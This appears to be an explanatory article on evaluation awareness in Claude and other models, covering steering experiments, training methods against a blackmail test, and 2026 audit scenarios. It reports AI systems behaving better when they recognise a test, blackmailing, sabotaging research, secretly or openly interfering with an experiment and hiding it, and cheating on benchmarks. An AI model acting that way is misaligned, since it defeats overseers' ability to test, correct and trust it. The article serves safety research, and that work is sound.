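Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety tests are supposed to predict behaviour outside the test, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get a perfect score and still be dangerous.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 in a range of artificial scenarios and found that it commented on being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. However, when the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, the snapshot did no better than its predecessors, so its ability to recognise tests had probably changed less than its tendency to mention them.

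Anthropic thinks the extra remarks are related to its expanded safety training, which included situations broadly similar to the tests. If so, such training weakens the tests by teaching the model both the desired response and what the tests look like. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been trained on descriptions of the scenarios, because its training data included web pages up to July 2025, the month after Anthropic published its study.

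One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI model sets up a situation and simulates the people and tools in it, while a judge model scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic added a filter that rejected obviously artificial messages before they reached the tested model. This cut evaluation awareness by about a quarter and raised misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

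### How much of the improvement was recognition?

Counting a model's remarks misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the recognition. Ideas in a language model correspond roughly to patterns of activity inside it, which researchers can strengthen or weaken while the model runs. Anthropic's researchers found 14 patterns linked to ideas such as fiction, fake content or taking part in a test, and weakened them one at a time while Sonnet 4.5 worked through the scenarios.

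| Scenarios | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions with the most damaging pattern weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots similar to its training data | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Framing someone for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Weakening ten random patterns by the same amount produced no harmful actions on the 100 honeypots, so the increase wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

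Anthropic emphasises that even the worst of these rates was below Sonnet 4's. For research sabotage, the difference between a few per cent and over 40% is large, and most of the improvement seems real. The honeypot results are much less reassuring, because with 100 prompts a rate of 9% is statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4's 11%. Most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the scenarios closest to its training data may therefore have come from recognising the test. But 8–9% was the worst result from 14 patterns, and most of the others gave between 0% and 5%.

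In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, an outside researcher says Sonnet 4.5 got perfect scores because it realised when it was being tested. This explanation is too strong for the sabotage results, unless suppressing the model's recognition of tests left most of that recognition intact, which is possible. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggests that recognising a test may remind it of its ethical principles. Even then, the test would overstate how well the model behaves without such a reminder.

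### Training on the test and training on advice

Kutasov and colleagues later compared several training methods for removing the fault. They worked mainly with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had pretrained before it published the scenarios, so the pretraining data couldn't have described them.

The researchers began by training directly against the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI had resisted the temptation, but the rate of harmful actions only fell from 22% to 15%.

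Anthropic then improved the examples by instructing Claude to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight while writing its responses. Anthropic removed these instructions before training. The new transcripts included the AI's reasons for refusing, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

| Extra training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average rate of harmful actions |
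|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was very different from the test. A user describes a dilemma they face, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the AI gives careful advice but doesn't have to act itself. Three million tokens of this data matched the result of 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

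The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

To see whether the improvements extended beyond the test, the researchers used a held-out assessment, an older version of Anthropic's automated audit that covers a much wider range of situations than the three honeypots. Training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

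This is a strong result because the two methods looked equally good on the original test. It is not completely independent of that test, though, because the researchers used honeypot scores to compare many datasets and so indirectly tuned the advice data to it. Lucky selection could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, and it wouldn't explain the better score on the wider audit. The experiments used one fairly old model and one company's methods, and the researchers acknowledge that others might get different results.

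In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues tested another indirect method by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which suggests that further training doesn't simply erase them.

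### Losing the warning

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 22% of all tempting situations. A company that tries ten of them has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure. If training then lowers the rate to 1% in situations like the test but not elsewhere, the chance of seeing a failure in ten test scenarios drops to 10%. The company will probably miss the problem, even though the model's users are hardly any safer.

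Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on a test can make sense for a narrow fault, such as a specific jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safety rules). The test then works like a regression test for a known bug. The blackmail test is different because its scenario was meant to represent a much broader tendency.

Sonnet 4.5's results fit the warning. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Opus 4.5 came later, and Anthropic used the indirect methods for it. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

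Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests without training on near-copies of them, so its score is better evidence than Sonnet 4.5's. But the scenarios have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, as models may have with SWE-bench.

### New scenarios in summer 2026

Anthropic and its collaborators kept looking for new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four. In simulations, AI agents secretly changed code, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

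In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 runs and Opus 4.8 in five. Openly blocking an experiment is much less serious than blackmail, but an agent still shouldn't do it without permission. The old scenarios would not have revealed this behaviour.

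Lynch and colleagues caution against using the rates to rank models. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, and by their method even a model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 16%. They also developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, and looking for behaviour of interest. Such a search tends to overstate the failure rates of the models it targets, whereas training on a test makes failures look too rare. Another model might have failed just as often in a version designed for it.

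The results also show that recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12, and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction.

### System cards in late 2026

Anthropic now uses a wider mix of evidence in its system cards and gives more attention to evaluation awareness. In January 2026, its *Alignment Science Blog* announced a new version of Petri, the open-source auditing tool, with 70 more scenarios and better safeguards against unrealistic ones. For Opus 4.8, which mentioned tests more often than other recent models, the company relied partly on pilot use by its own staff and on simulated workplaces that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real ones. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's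 card, questions whether this counts as mitigating the problem.

Anthropic has not become more confident as its evidence has improved. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which were outside the alignment audit.

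For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic checked the model's internal activity, as well as its remarks, for signs that it recognized a test. An AI investigator read this activity for each audit transcript, and a judge model scored whether recognizing a test had influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the score was high enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This shows how often recognition affected the model's choices, cheema complains, but not whether it made them better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit's results for it.

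*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simple experiment that measured the effect directly by adding one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The experiment's result is tentative and comes from one artificial environment, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's could make a dishonest model look safe.

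Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice data was therefore probably not typical, and good results on tests that resemble the training data deserve particular suspicion.

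### Does a held-out assessment stay held out?

The wider audit gave Kutasov and colleagues independent evidence because they had not trained on it. But Anthropic runs such audits on every major model, and the researchers say their standard process includes repeatedly adjusting their solutions until they work on held-out tests. If the company keeps the training methods that do well on an audit and drops the others, it gradually optimises for the audit, even if no audit scenario enters the training data.

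The formula used in ease.ml/ci gives a rough estimate of how reusing a test increases its margin of error. Sonnet 4.5's audit drew on about 400 basic scenario ideas. If these were independent samples and Anthropic used the average score once, the margin of error would be about six percentage points with 95% confidence. If developers learned only whether each model passed, the margin would be about 11 points after ten models and about 22 after 50. In practice, Anthropic's researchers get far more feedback than this, because they test many snapshots, see scores on 18 measures and read the transcripts.

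The damage is probably much smaller than this worst case, as it was for ImageNet. But image classifiers couldn't recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the ImageNet result is only partly reassuring here.

Automation could speed up the tuning. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and succeeded on all ten without reducing the models' capabilities. An automated researcher can try far more fixes than a person can, so it needs a separate set of tests whose results it never sees.

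New scenarios help only if they differ enough from the old ones. Changing only the executive's name or the company wouldn't have revealed that training on near-copies of the test had failed to fix the broader fault. The people and models that write the tests also need to vary. Claude models ran and judged most of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and they may share blind spots with the model they were testing. Anthropic reduced this risk by repeating part of the audit with models from OpenAI and Google as additional auditors and judges.

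Outside testers offer more independence, but they can still rely on the developer's materials. The AI Security Institute built its tests of Sonnet 4.5 on a tool that Anthropic had shared and on the original agentic misalignment scenario, so a model trained to handle that scenario might have had an advantage in those tests too.

A stricter option, which nostalgebraist raised in 2025, is to hold back some tests until all other work on a model is finished and use their results only once. This works well if the model passes, but if it fails, the company will try to fix the fault and want to run the same tests again.
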